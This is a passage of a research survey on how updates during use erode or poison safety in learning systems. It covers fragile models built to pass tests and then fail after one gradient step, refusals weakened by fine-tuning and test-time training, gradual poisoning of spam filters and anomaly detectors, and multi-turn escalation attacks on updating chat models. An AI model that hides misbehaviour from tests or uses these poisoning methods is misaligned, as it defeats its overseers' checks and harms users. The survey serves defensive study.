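Bakman and colleagues measured how many hidden sequences a model can hold by training adapters of different sizes on Llama to output random token sequences only after an update. The number of hidden sequences grew roughly in proportion to the adapter's rank, which ranged from 2 to 16. They describe this as evidence that larger models can hold more hidden sequences, but the experiment varied the number of trainable weights within one model, not the model's size.

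The fragile language models did not give exactly the same answers as the ordinary ones before the update, unlike the pairs in the theorem, so a thorough enough test might have distinguished them. Bakman and colleagues respond that a builder could add any known test to the training data. This would not work against a test the builder has never seen, although the fragile models did pass AdvBench without training on it.

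### Whether ordinary models have this weakness

The main objection is that Bakman and colleagues built these models to fail. They acknowledge this and leave open whether such extreme fragility ever arises in normal training. *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, a blog post about the work, calls the theorems existence results and says normal training is unlikely to produce such models.

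An older proof supports that judgement for the two-weight example. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves that, in networks with common simple activation functions, training with infinitely small steps keeps the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers constant. In the two-weight model, that difference is a² − b², which is 0 for (1, 1) and about 10,000 for (100, 0.01). Training that starts with small, similar weights would therefore not reach the unbalanced model. The proof does not cover the optimisers used for modern language models or all of their layers, and it does not rule out other causes of fragility.

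The ordinary models in Bakman and colleagues' experiments mostly withstood a single step, but Mistral was a striking exception. Its average harm score on AdvBench rose from 1.62 to 4.24 out of 5 after one of the larger steps on the second instruction collection. That step size was too large for this model, which produced degenerate output after an equally large step on the original examples. The result is therefore better evidence that large updates are risky than that the model contained a hidden trigger.

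The experiments therefore show that passing black-box tests is not evidence against this kind of fragility, though they do not show that ordinary models have it. If two models give identical answers, no black-box test can change the odds of which one is being tested. Suppose a tester believes that one in a million of a developer's models has such a hidden failure. If a model with the failure would give the same answers as a sound one, then after ten million clean answers the tester should still put the chance of failure at one in a million. Reassurance has to come from other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model. Bakman and colleagues recommend examining the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after updates.

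Training matters especially for models designed to update, because developers may already optimise how these models behave after updates. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) let a model take gradient steps on each training text, then adjusted its starting weights to reduce its prediction error after those steps. In a small comparison, the updates helped little when the starting weights had been trained without regard to them. The fragile models came from a similar procedure with a harmful goal. Tandon and colleagues' goal was better text prediction, which doesn't reward a model for hiding misbehaviour. It doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests either, though a developer could add that reward.

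The theorem also applies more directly to some updating models than to others, because it concerns updates that happen after the tests. It applies in full to shared weights that a company retrains after the tests, and to a session adapter if testers examine the base model with updating switched off. A matrix state updates during every test, so testers who use long inputs can observe its effects. If two models with matrix states gave the same outputs for every possible text of every length, they would also behave the same after any conversation, but testers can try only a tiny share of those texts.

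## Loss of safety training through ordinary updates

Erosion is the loss of trained safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, through updates that nobody intended to be harmful. It can happen to ordinary models when they train on something unrelated to safety. Researchers first measured it in fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models for one pass over Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after training, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. The share with the worst rating rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Dolly, a second instruction collection, increased harmful answers nearly as much.

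### Why harmless training weakens refusals

A model refuses harmful requests using the same weights it uses for everything else, so training on unrelated text can make its refusals less reliable. Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites the weights an old skill relied on. The other is a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. Instruction datasets train the model to do what it is asked, so it could become more willing to comply with harmful requests without forgetting anything. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adopts the first explanation for the higher attack success rates it reports in Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B after training on maths, sentiment and code.

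Refusals are also easy to remove because they depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models token by token on harmful answers, before and after safety training, and found that the two versions differed mostly in the first few tokens. Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of harmful requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its answer with an apology and a refusal.

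Safety training can therefore succeed by making a few opening words more likely, and the usual methods do little to change how the model continues after them. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. During trial-and-error training, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful text that would be penalized.

A small change in the opening probabilities can have a large effect. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99 per cent of the time, so the odds are 99 to 1. An update that cuts those odds by a factor of 20 lowers the share of refusals to 83 per cent and raises the share of other openings from 1 to 17 per cent. This takes a shift of only about 3 in the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

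Qi and colleagues tested the role of a response's opening tokens by fine-tuning Llama-2 to summarise dialogues. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's attack success rate from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones, the rate rose to only 3.2 per cent, and the summaries were almost as good. But ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the rate for Gemma 7B, from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent, even though its safety training was also concentrated in the opening tokens. This concentration therefore makes the loss of safety training possible but does not determine how much is lost.

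How far into an answer safety training reaches depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. Earlier, Qi and colleagues used a different method to deepen Llama-2's refusals, and that version lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data.

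### What an eroded model still recognises

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that stop refusing also stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, as they might if forgetting were the whole explanation. They studied 138 versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, each version fine-tuned only on harmless data. In 84 of the versions, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points.

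The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to separate harmful from harmless requests. They trained the probes on each original model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. One set of probes used the activity at the last token of the user's request, and the other used the activity at the last token before the answer, which belongs to the fixed text that marks the start of the model's turn.

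At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that fulfilled 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. Just before the answer, however, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk, typically to 38 per cent of its original size in versions with weakened refusals and 87 per cent in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those the model went on to fulfil had moved furthest.

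The models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had less influence on their internal state when they began to answer. Samuel Knoche's essay had raised the possibility that later learning would change what a model represents as harm. That mostly did not happen here, although the gap at the end of the request fell to 84 per cent of its original size on requests from unfamiliar collections. Cao and colleagues measured a correlation and do not claim that the shift before the answer causes the model to comply.

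The result also affects where a developer should place a probe that monitors a model's internal activity. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's assessment of harm is clearest at the tokens that open its turn. In Cao and colleagues' weakened models, a probe at the last of these tokens typically missed 39 per cent of harmful requests at its original threshold, while a probe at the end of the request missed at most 3 per cent.

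Some kinds of training data were much riskier than others. In the main experiment, training an adapter on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs across seven models. Training on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, but maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Runs that differed only in their random starting conditions varied by up to 26 points, so one successful test of an update procedure is weak evidence that the next run will be safe.

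In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 points over 200 steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps. Each step used eight examples, so the first 200 ordinary examples were enough to raise compliance noticeably.

### Gradient steps on the request itself

Test-time training can take only a few steps, far fewer than fine-tuning, on text that contains no model answers. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, measured whether such short updates also weaken refusals. In their clean-prompt experiment, they trained a model for up to ten gradient steps to better predict the text of a harmful request, had it respond to the request, and then restored its original weights.

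The evaluation used 50 requests from AdvBench and sampled ten answers to each. The table gives the attack success rate over the ten answers (ASR@10), in per cent, for seven open models with updates to an adapter. The column without updates shows the frozen models as a control.

| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
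| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 4.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

Antonelli and colleagues report that the average rose from 4 to 17 per cent. They calculated the 17 per cent from each model's highest result, regardless of how many steps produced it. A service would have to choose the number of steps in advance, and at any fixed number the average was 12.9 per cent or lower.

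Picking the highest of four results also inflates the average, even when updates have no effect. If every request had a 4 per cent chance of success in each run, the highest of four runs would average about 7 per cent. This selection could account for about 3 of the 13 points.

Llama 3 70B's rise from 4 to 8 per cent means that only two more of the 50 requests succeeded. The increases for the three smaller Qwen models and Llama 3 8B are too large to dismiss as a difference of a few requests. On a second set of 100 requests, the average rose from 4.7 to 23.3 per cent by the same method of selection, and the three smaller Qwen models again changed most after one step.

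Harm did not rise steadily with more steps. After ten steps, the average score was almost back to where it started. Overfitting may explain part of the decline, since a model that has trained too hard on one sentence can produce nonsense, which the researchers counted as safe. A low score after many steps therefore does not prove that the refusals came back.

The two largest models barely changed, but this may not be because of their size, since the researchers adapted the update settings from smaller models instead of tuning them separately. On Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, clean-prompt updates had no effect on Qwen3 8B or the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Qwen3 8B had reached 16 per cent on the researchers' own machines, so the effect depends on details of the update as well as on the model.

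The researchers used only the harmful request in each update and reset the weights after every answer. The experiment therefore shows that a brief update can weaken refusals without any example of a harmful answer. They did not test the effect of a long series of harmless messages. When they used update data that encouraged harmful answers, average ASR@10 exceeded 90 per cent, and they proposed a detector for such updates.

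Degenerate answers can also mislead the judges that score these experiments. Such an answer may begin by agreeing to help and then repeat itself, and a judge may count it as harmful because of its opening. Antonelli and colleagues warn that this can inflate attack success rates by up to 13 percentage points. The figure comes from a test in which they added 50 degenerate answers to 300 that people had already labelled. The judge called all 50 harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91 to 78 per cent. The error in another study would depend on how many of its answers were degenerate. In their own success rates, Antonelli and colleagues count an answer only if one check finds it valid and another finds it harmful.

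### Learning from a majority vote

Some systems learn from their own answers during inference. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and updates its weights to make matching answers more likely. The method needs no answer key, and the updates build up from one question to the next.

Suppose a model refuses a request 60 per cent of the time, and the system counts all refusals as one answer and all compliant replies as another. With 64 votes, refusal would win about 93 per cent of the time. Each win makes refusal more likely, so the model should move towards always refusing. By the same process, a model that started by complying 60 per cent of the time should move towards always complying.

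Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* with five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models learned from competition maths problems, either alone or mixed with other prompts. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, on JailbreakV-28k, a collection of prompts written to get around refusals.

| Model | Before | Maths only | Maths and harmful prompts | Maths and harmless instructions |
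|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 | 24 | 5 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Updating on maths alone had little effect on safety. Updating on harmful prompts made four of the five models safer, because the models already refused most of them and the vote rewarded refusing. Ordinary instructions made all five less safe, by 2 to 16 points. Khattar and colleagues explain that rewarding the models for following instructions also made them more likely to follow harmful ones. Leaving updating on during a test with harmful prompts could mislead the tester, because the test itself may strengthen the refusals it is meant to measure.

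Khattar and colleagues conclude that majority voting strengthens whichever behaviour already dominates. Their results support this more strongly for refusal than for compliance. Three models initially complied with most of the harmful prompts in a collection. After learning from similar prompts, one model's compliance rate rose from 82 to 94 per cent, another's stayed nearly level at 88 per cent, and the third's fell from 74 per cent to zero.

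The system's vote counting may explain the third case, because it compared only the last token of each answer. Refusals tend to end alike, while harmful answers end in many different ways. If 20 of 64 answers are refusals with the same ending and the other 44 all end differently, refusal wins the vote with less than a third of the answers. The direction of the change can therefore depend on a software detail unrelated to safety.

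Safer behaviour came with weaker reasoning. Learning from maths problems alone raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy on them from 24.0 to 37.7 per cent, but with harmful prompts mixed in, it reached only 32.3 to 36.0 per cent. Across the five models and three collections of harmful prompts, accuracy ended 1.5 to 14 points lower than with maths alone. In one case, Llama 3 8B fell from 6.5 per cent to zero. The researchers found models reusing stock phrases on unrelated problems, including one that often called a problem a classic and gave the answer as 0. Mixing in harmless instructions instead also reduced accuracy, by 0.4 to 14.6 points, so these models became both less safe and worse at maths than with maths alone.

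Training on majority votes can make a model worse at some problems even as its average score rises. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual maths problems during this kind of training. Across three models, performance fell on 21.6 per cent of problems, while only 0.7 per cent went from unsolved to solved. The average still rose because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve. Llama 3.2 3B got worse on 53.8 per cent of one benchmark's problems while its overall accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent. Once a wrong answer won the vote, the model produced the right one less and less often and rarely recovered on that problem.

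Lin and colleagues did not test refusals, but the same process could lock in compliance with particular requests even as the average attack success rate falls. Testers can check for this by comparing results for each request before and after the updates.

### Layers that learn as they read

Almost all of this evidence concerns gradient steps on adapters or whole models. Little is known about the loss of safety training in layers designed to change their weights during inference, such as the neural memory that Titans combines with attention. A search found no tests of refusals in layers of this type. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, tested the design on language modelling, recommendations and time-series forecasting.

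Research on related systems also focuses on performance. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 papers on test-time training and memory to check which claims the papers' evidence supported. The main evidence for layers with test-time training, and for the end-to-end system that Tandon and colleagues built, was better text prediction or better performance on long inputs. The review assessed claims about memory, not safety, so it does not rule out a safety test elsewhere.

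Results from adapters may not carry over to these layers, because a developer can run safety training while a learned memory is already updating. Tandon and colleagues' system is closer to the clean-prompt experiment, but its training prepared the starting weights for gradient steps, which was not true of the models Antonelli and colleagues tested. Existing results don't show whether that preparation helps the model keep refusing harmful requests.

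To find out how a learned memory affects refusals, researchers would have to send harmful requests to a model after it has read other text. Watching the loss that the updates reduce would not be enough. Song and colleagues applied single adapter updates on invented facts to Qwen3 models of three sizes. The updates made the correct answers more probable, but the models never produced those answers when asked, so loss can change while behaviour stays the same. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, training meant only to improve prediction of harmless answers weakened refusals.

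## How users corrupted online learning systems before language models

Poisoning, unlike erosion, involves an attacker, who chooses inputs so that the resulting updates corrupt the system's later behaviour. Security researchers have studied it since the mid-2000s in online learning systems, which keep training on the data they receive during use. Those systems were much simpler than language models, so researchers could measure what an attacker gained and, for one type of detector, prove a limit on it.

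### Poisoning and evasion

A spammer can evade a filter by disguising a message, for example by misspelling words that the filter associates with spam. Evasion does not change the filter. A spammer can also poison the filter by sending messages that it will train on, so that it misjudges other people's mail later.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced a classification of attacks on learning systems that many later studies adopted. Causative attacks (poisoning) influence training, while exploratory attacks (evasion) leave it alone. Integrity attacks let harmful inputs through, while availability attacks cause so many errors that people can no longer use the system. An attack can also be targeted at a few particular inputs or indiscriminate.

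| | Integrity: harmful inputs get through | Availability: the system becomes unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning (causative) | A detector learns to treat an attack as normal traffic | A spam filter learns to block ordinary mail |
| Evasion (exploratory) | Disguised spam passes an unchanged filter | Junk data sets off constant false alarms in an unchanged detector |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) later added privacy attacks, which use a system's responses to infer confidential information the system learned from.

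Comparing a system with a copy that has updating switched off can distinguish poisoning from evasion. A disguised message still gets past the copy, but a poisoning message has no effect on the copy's later decisions. Barreno and colleagues warned that online learning could make poisoning easier, because the system is supposed to change over time and an attacker can shape that change. They also warned that gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

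### Spam filters and the share of training mail

Early evidence came from spam filters that learn which words are typical of spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment at Dalhousie University in which researchers added common English words to the spam that a filter was trained and tested on. The filter's precision, the share of messages flagged as spam that were spam, fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another.

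In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured how much mail an attacker would need to ruin SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. It combines the scores of the words in a message that best distinguish spam from legitimate mail, then labels the message as spam, legitimate or unsure. The researchers assumed that an organisation retrained the filter regularly on everyone's incoming mail.

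They also assumed that every attack message would be correctly labelled as spam. These messages contained many ordinary words, so the filter gave those words higher spam scores. When such messages made up 1 per cent of a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail, enough that most users would have been better off without it.

The 1 per cent figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2 per cent of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the original mail. Limiting the number of messages per sender would therefore do little to limit a sender's influence on the filter.

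Even so, a proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, cited by Barreno and colleagues, suggests that a small share of bad data can be a serious problem. It shows that, in general, a learner can guarantee an error rate of ε only if an attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of its training data. For an error rate of 1 per cent, the limit is just under 1 per cent of the data. This is the worst case over all kinds of learning problems, so a particular system may tolerate more.

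Nelson and colleagues also tested an attack on single messages, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who could guess only 30 per cent of the words in a message changed how the filter classified it in 60 per cent of cases. The test used 20 target messages, so the percentage is imprecise. A targeted attack can leave the filter working for everyone else, which makes it harder to notice.

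### Worm signatures learned from correctly labelled data

A worm is a program that spreads by breaking into one computer after another. In the early 2000s, researchers built systems that collected samples of a worm's network traffic and automatically produced a signature, a pattern that a network could use to block further copies. One such system, Polygraph, looked for strings of bytes that appeared in every sample. A worm can vary most of its content, but it often must include certain strings to exploit a flaw.

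Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* (2006) that an attacker could use genuine worm samples to mislead Polygraph, a system that learns worm signatures. If the samples also share irrelevant strings, Polygraph may include those strings in the signature. Later copies of the worm can then evade detection by omitting them. In a scenario otherwise favourable to the defenders, Polygraph would normally have stopped a worm after it infected 0.5 per cent of vulnerable computers. With misleading samples, the worm infected 33 per cent.

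All the labels in this attack were correct, as they were in the attack on SpamBayes, so checking the labels would not have stopped either attack. The learner went wrong because the attacker controlled which features appeared together in the examples.

Newsome and colleagues assumed that the learner kept all its old samples and added new ones to them. An irrelevant string drops out of the signature if even one sample lacks it, so the learner gradually discards such strings as its collection grows. They considered keeping the old samples crucial because a learner that started again with only the latest ones might never find the right signature.

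Poisoning could also make signature generators block legitimate traffic. Huang and colleagues describe such an attack on another system, Autograph. A computer first behaved as though it was infected and then sent traffic resembling that of a legitimate service, so Autograph learned to block the service.

### Network traffic that grows slowly

Some detectors have no examples of attacks to learn from, so they learn what normal data looks like and flag anything that differs. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested such a detector on data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main sites. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in how traffic on different links rises and falls together. It learned these patterns from one week's traffic and flagged traffic that did not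 fit them the next week.

The researchers simulated an attacker who added irregular traffic to one route during the training week, so that large swings on that route looked normal. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4 per cent of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. Increasing traffic on the affected links by an average of 4 per cent during training doubled that rate, and an increase of 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. Using more principal components did not help.

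Increasing the added traffic gradually was even more effective. When it raised the volume by 5 per cent each week for three weeks, an attack had a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection. Each retraining made the detector less likely to flag the next increase. Huang and colleagues found the same trade-off over longer periods. Faster growth corrupted the detector within a few weeks, but slower growth, which took many weeks, was harder to notice.

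Some systems that retrain on unverified data are harder to corrupt than others. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and keep training during use, and found them comparatively robust to poisoning. This result applies to one type of network and one type of data.

### How far an attacker can move a detector

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated the greatest effect that poisoning could have on a simpler detector. The detector represents each input as a point and keeps a centre, c, which starts as the average of past inputs. It accepts a new point x if x lies within a fixed radius of the centre, here 1, and rejects it otherwise. It then updates the centre using each accepted point:

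new c = c + (x − c)/n

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a point far outside the accepted region. A single point helps the attacker most if it lies at the edge of that region, in the direction of the goal. Then x − c has length 1, and the centre moves by 1/n. The accepted region moves with it, so the next point can lie a little further out.

If n stays at 100, each point moves the centre by 1/100, and a thousand points can move it by 10 without the detector flagging any of them as abnormal. Keeping n fixed amounts to forgetting, because each update multiplies the weight of everything learned earlier by 0.99.

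Now suppose the centre is the mean of all points so far, starting from 100. The influence of each new point shrinks as the collection grows, and the total shift after i attack points is about

1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/(100 + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/100)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a thousand points, the limit is ln 11, or about 2.4.

| Attack points accepted | Shift when the detector forgets (n = 100) | Maximum shift when it keeps everything |
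|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.40 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.62 |

An attacker needs a thousand points to move the centre by 10 if the detector discards old data, and about 2.2 million if it keeps everything. But a detector that keeps everything adapts more and more slowly, and developers use online learning so that a system can follow legitimate changes. A larger fixed n is a compromise. With n = 1,000, the thousand points would move the centre by only 1, but the detector would also take ten times as long to adapt to legitimate changes.

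Kloft and Laskov tried having the detector discard the stored point nearest to each new one, which keeps the remaining points more varied. Attack points still shifted the detector in proportion to their number, and the shift grew faster when the data had more dimensions.

These calculations assume that the attacker supplies all the new data and knows the detector's exact state. If ordinary users supply some of it, their data pulls the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the traffic and D the distance the centre has already moved. On average, each new point pushes the centre forward by ν/n and pulls it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance when

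D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker with 5 per cent of the traffic can therefore move the centre by only about 0.05 on average, however long the attack lasts. With 20 per cent, the limit is 0.25. But when a session adapter learns only from one user's messages, that user supplies all the data, so ν is 1 and the formula gives no limit.

The formula also assumes that the detector keeps accepting all ordinary points, however far its centre has moved. If the detector learns only from the points it accepts, poisoning can stop it from learning from ordinary data. Suppose all ordinary points lie within 1 of the original centre. Once the centre has moved by more than 2, the detector rejects all of them. Even if the attacker then stops, ordinary traffic cannot bring the centre back, and someone has to restore an earlier version.

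These numbers do not apply to neural networks, because a network has no single centre to track. A small change in a network's weights can also cause a large change in behaviour, as Fan and colleagues found when they damaged a few rows of one matrix. Kloft and Laskov themselves argue that a security analysis has to address particular attacks on particular learning algorithms.

### What happened to Tay

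Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Twitter, on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day after it posted racist and sexist messages. The public evidence that users corrupted Tay by teaching it is incomplete, although people often cite it as an example of this.

In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users who had exploited a vulnerability. The post did not identify the vulnerability or explain whether conversations had changed Tay's parameters. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* referred to users abusing Tay's "commenting skills", which also leaves it unclear whether the parameters changed.

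There is some evidence that Tay learned from its users. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as saying that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, making the experience more personal. But a system can personalise its answers by storing facts about a user, without changing any weights. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes Tay as using people's responses to refine its conversational model, but Microsoft's statement does not confirm this.

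At least some of Tay's offensive posts required no learning. Neowin reported that users could tell the chatbot to repeat what they had written, and that this produced some of the worst posts. If Tay only copied a message, the user had misused an existing function, which would be closer to evasion than to poisoning, and the same request would have worked on a frozen copy of the chatbot.

Microsoft could have tested the explanations by sending the same messages to a copy of Tay restored to its state at launch. If the copy gave the same offensive answers without the earlier conversations, learning could not have caused them. Without that comparison, the incident is weak evidence that users poisoned Tay's weights, though it strongly suggests that Microsoft failed to anticipate how people would use a public chatbot.

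### Image classifiers that adapt to their inputs

The problem later arose in neural networks that classify images and update during inference. A classifier trained on clear photographs may do badly on foggy ones. Test-time adaptation tries to correct this by adjusting the model to the images it receives, without labels. Some methods update the parameters to make the model more confident in its answers, while others train it on its own predictions.

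Another common adjustment uses batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values using their mean and spread across a group of images. If the service calculates these statistics from the images it is classifying, each image can affect the answers for all the others in its group.

For example, suppose a simplified classifier compares one internal value for each image with the group's mean. Nine images have the values 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, so the mean is 2 and the last three images are above it. If someone adds a tenth image with the value 22, the mean rises to 4. Those three images are now below the mean, so the classifier changes its answer for them even though the images haven't changed.

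*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2023) showed that this kind of interference can be deliberate. An attacker who manipulated a small set of test images could change a classifier's predictions for other, harmless images. The attacker did not need the training data or the ability to alter other people's images, but the study assumed that the attacker could see those images.

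It is less clear how easily someone could do this to a real service. Earlier studies of this kind often gave the attacker access to the model's current weights. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that this overestimates what attackers can do, since the weights keep changing as the model adapts. It proposes a more realistic test in which the attacker lacks this access and can send only a limited number of queries, counting harmless ones sent to gather information. Success rates measured with full access to the weights are best read as worst cases.

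### Early defences and their limits

One defence replaces averages with robust statistics, which a few extreme values cannot shift far. In the example above, the median of the nine values is 2, and it stays at 2 after someone adds 22. Wu and colleagues explored a similar change to batch normalisation, and also explored starting from a model trained to resist manipulated images. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed a robust version of the PCA detector for network traffic. Poisoning distorted it much less than the original detector.

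Robust statistics protect less well against many values that each look normal. If someone adds four images with the value 3 to the original nine, the median rises from 2 to 3, while the mean rises only to 2.3. None of the four is an outlier, so a rule that rejects extreme values would accept them all.

*The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) studied systems that assign coordinates to computers to predict the delay between them. Defences for these systems rejected reports that differed too much from recent ones. An attacker could defeat these defences gradually by making many small changes, each within the permitted range.

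Kloft and Laskov proposed that the detector return to a safe saved state and temporarily stop updating if it starts to reject more than a set share of ordinary traffic. They proved that this check, combined with a limit on the attacker's share of traffic, keeps the average shift of the detector's centre small. With 5 per cent of the traffic and a false-alarm limit of 0.5 per cent, an attacker could move the centre by at most about 0.06.

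Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on recorded web requests and 20 types of attack. According to the theory, an attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic to make the detector accept an attack, depending on its type. In a simulation of the attack that needed the most, poisoning failed with 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded with 16 per cent, close to the prediction. The check delays learning, because the detector has to collect enough new data to estimate its false-alarm rate before training on any of it. They suggest a delay of 24 hours as an example, during which the detector cannot adapt.

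Nelson and colleagues tested each message's effect before letting SpamBayes learn from it. They trained small filters with and without the message, compared their accuracy on other mail, and excluded the message from training if it lowered accuracy too much. This excluded every message in the indiscriminate attacks and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. The margin was fairly narrow. On a validation set of 50 messages, each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while the most damaging ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4.

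The same test failed against targeted attacks, because an attack on one future message may do no visible harm to test mail that doesn't include that message. Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds after each retraining. Legitimate mail no longer ended up as spam, but the filter labelled almost all real spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1 per cent of the training mail.

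Developers can also make a system harder to corrupt by limiting how much it learns from new data, for instance by penalising large departures from what they already know. Barreno and colleagues point out that this also reduces the influence of legitimate data, so the system adapts more slowly.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack on adapting image classifiers that is designed to cause errors only on images that carry a chosen mark and to leave the handling of other images mostly unchanged. An operator who measured overall accuracy on unmarked images could miss it. Earlier attacks mostly caused errors on images of all kinds or on a whole class of images, which an operator might notice.

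## Language models whose inputs write lasting changes

In a chat service with a session adapter, the model answers each message and the service then trains on it, so the message also affects how the model answers later ones. A user can therefore write both the training data and the request that the updated model will answer. The attackers who poisoned SpamBayes, by contrast, supplied training mail that caused the filter to mishandle other people's messages.

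With θ for the slow weights, φ for the adapter and C for the conversation so far, Feng and colleagues describe turn t of such a session in two steps:

reply_t = model(θ, φ_(t−1), C_t, message_t)

φ_t = update(φ_(t−1), message_t)

The message and the reply then become part of the conversation. An early message can therefore influence a later answer through both the visible conversation, as in any chatbot, and the altered parameters. People have long used conversation alone to talk ordinary chatbots out of their rules over several messages. The frozen control keeps φ at zero for the whole session, so earlier messages can influence answers only through the conversation.

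### What updating added

Feng and colleagues took 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. For each, they prepared a fixed series of messages on one topic that moved from a harmless request to a harmful one. The service trained on every message except the last, and a judge scored its answer to the last. Antonelli and colleagues instead reset the weights after every answer, so changes did not build up over a conversation.

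The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Single answer, frozen | Single answer, updating | Best of ten, frozen | Best of ten, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 59 | 72 | 67 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 | 63 | 69 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 31 | 20 | 51 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13 | 23 | 19 | 43 |
| Average | 34.25 | 47.25 | 43.75 | 66.00 |

Updating raised the average by 13.00 points on single answers and 22.25 points on the best of ten. Each model was tested on 100 requests, so Gemma's rise on single answers is ten requests, and chance might explain part of it. Chance is much less likely to explain a rise in all four models on both measures.

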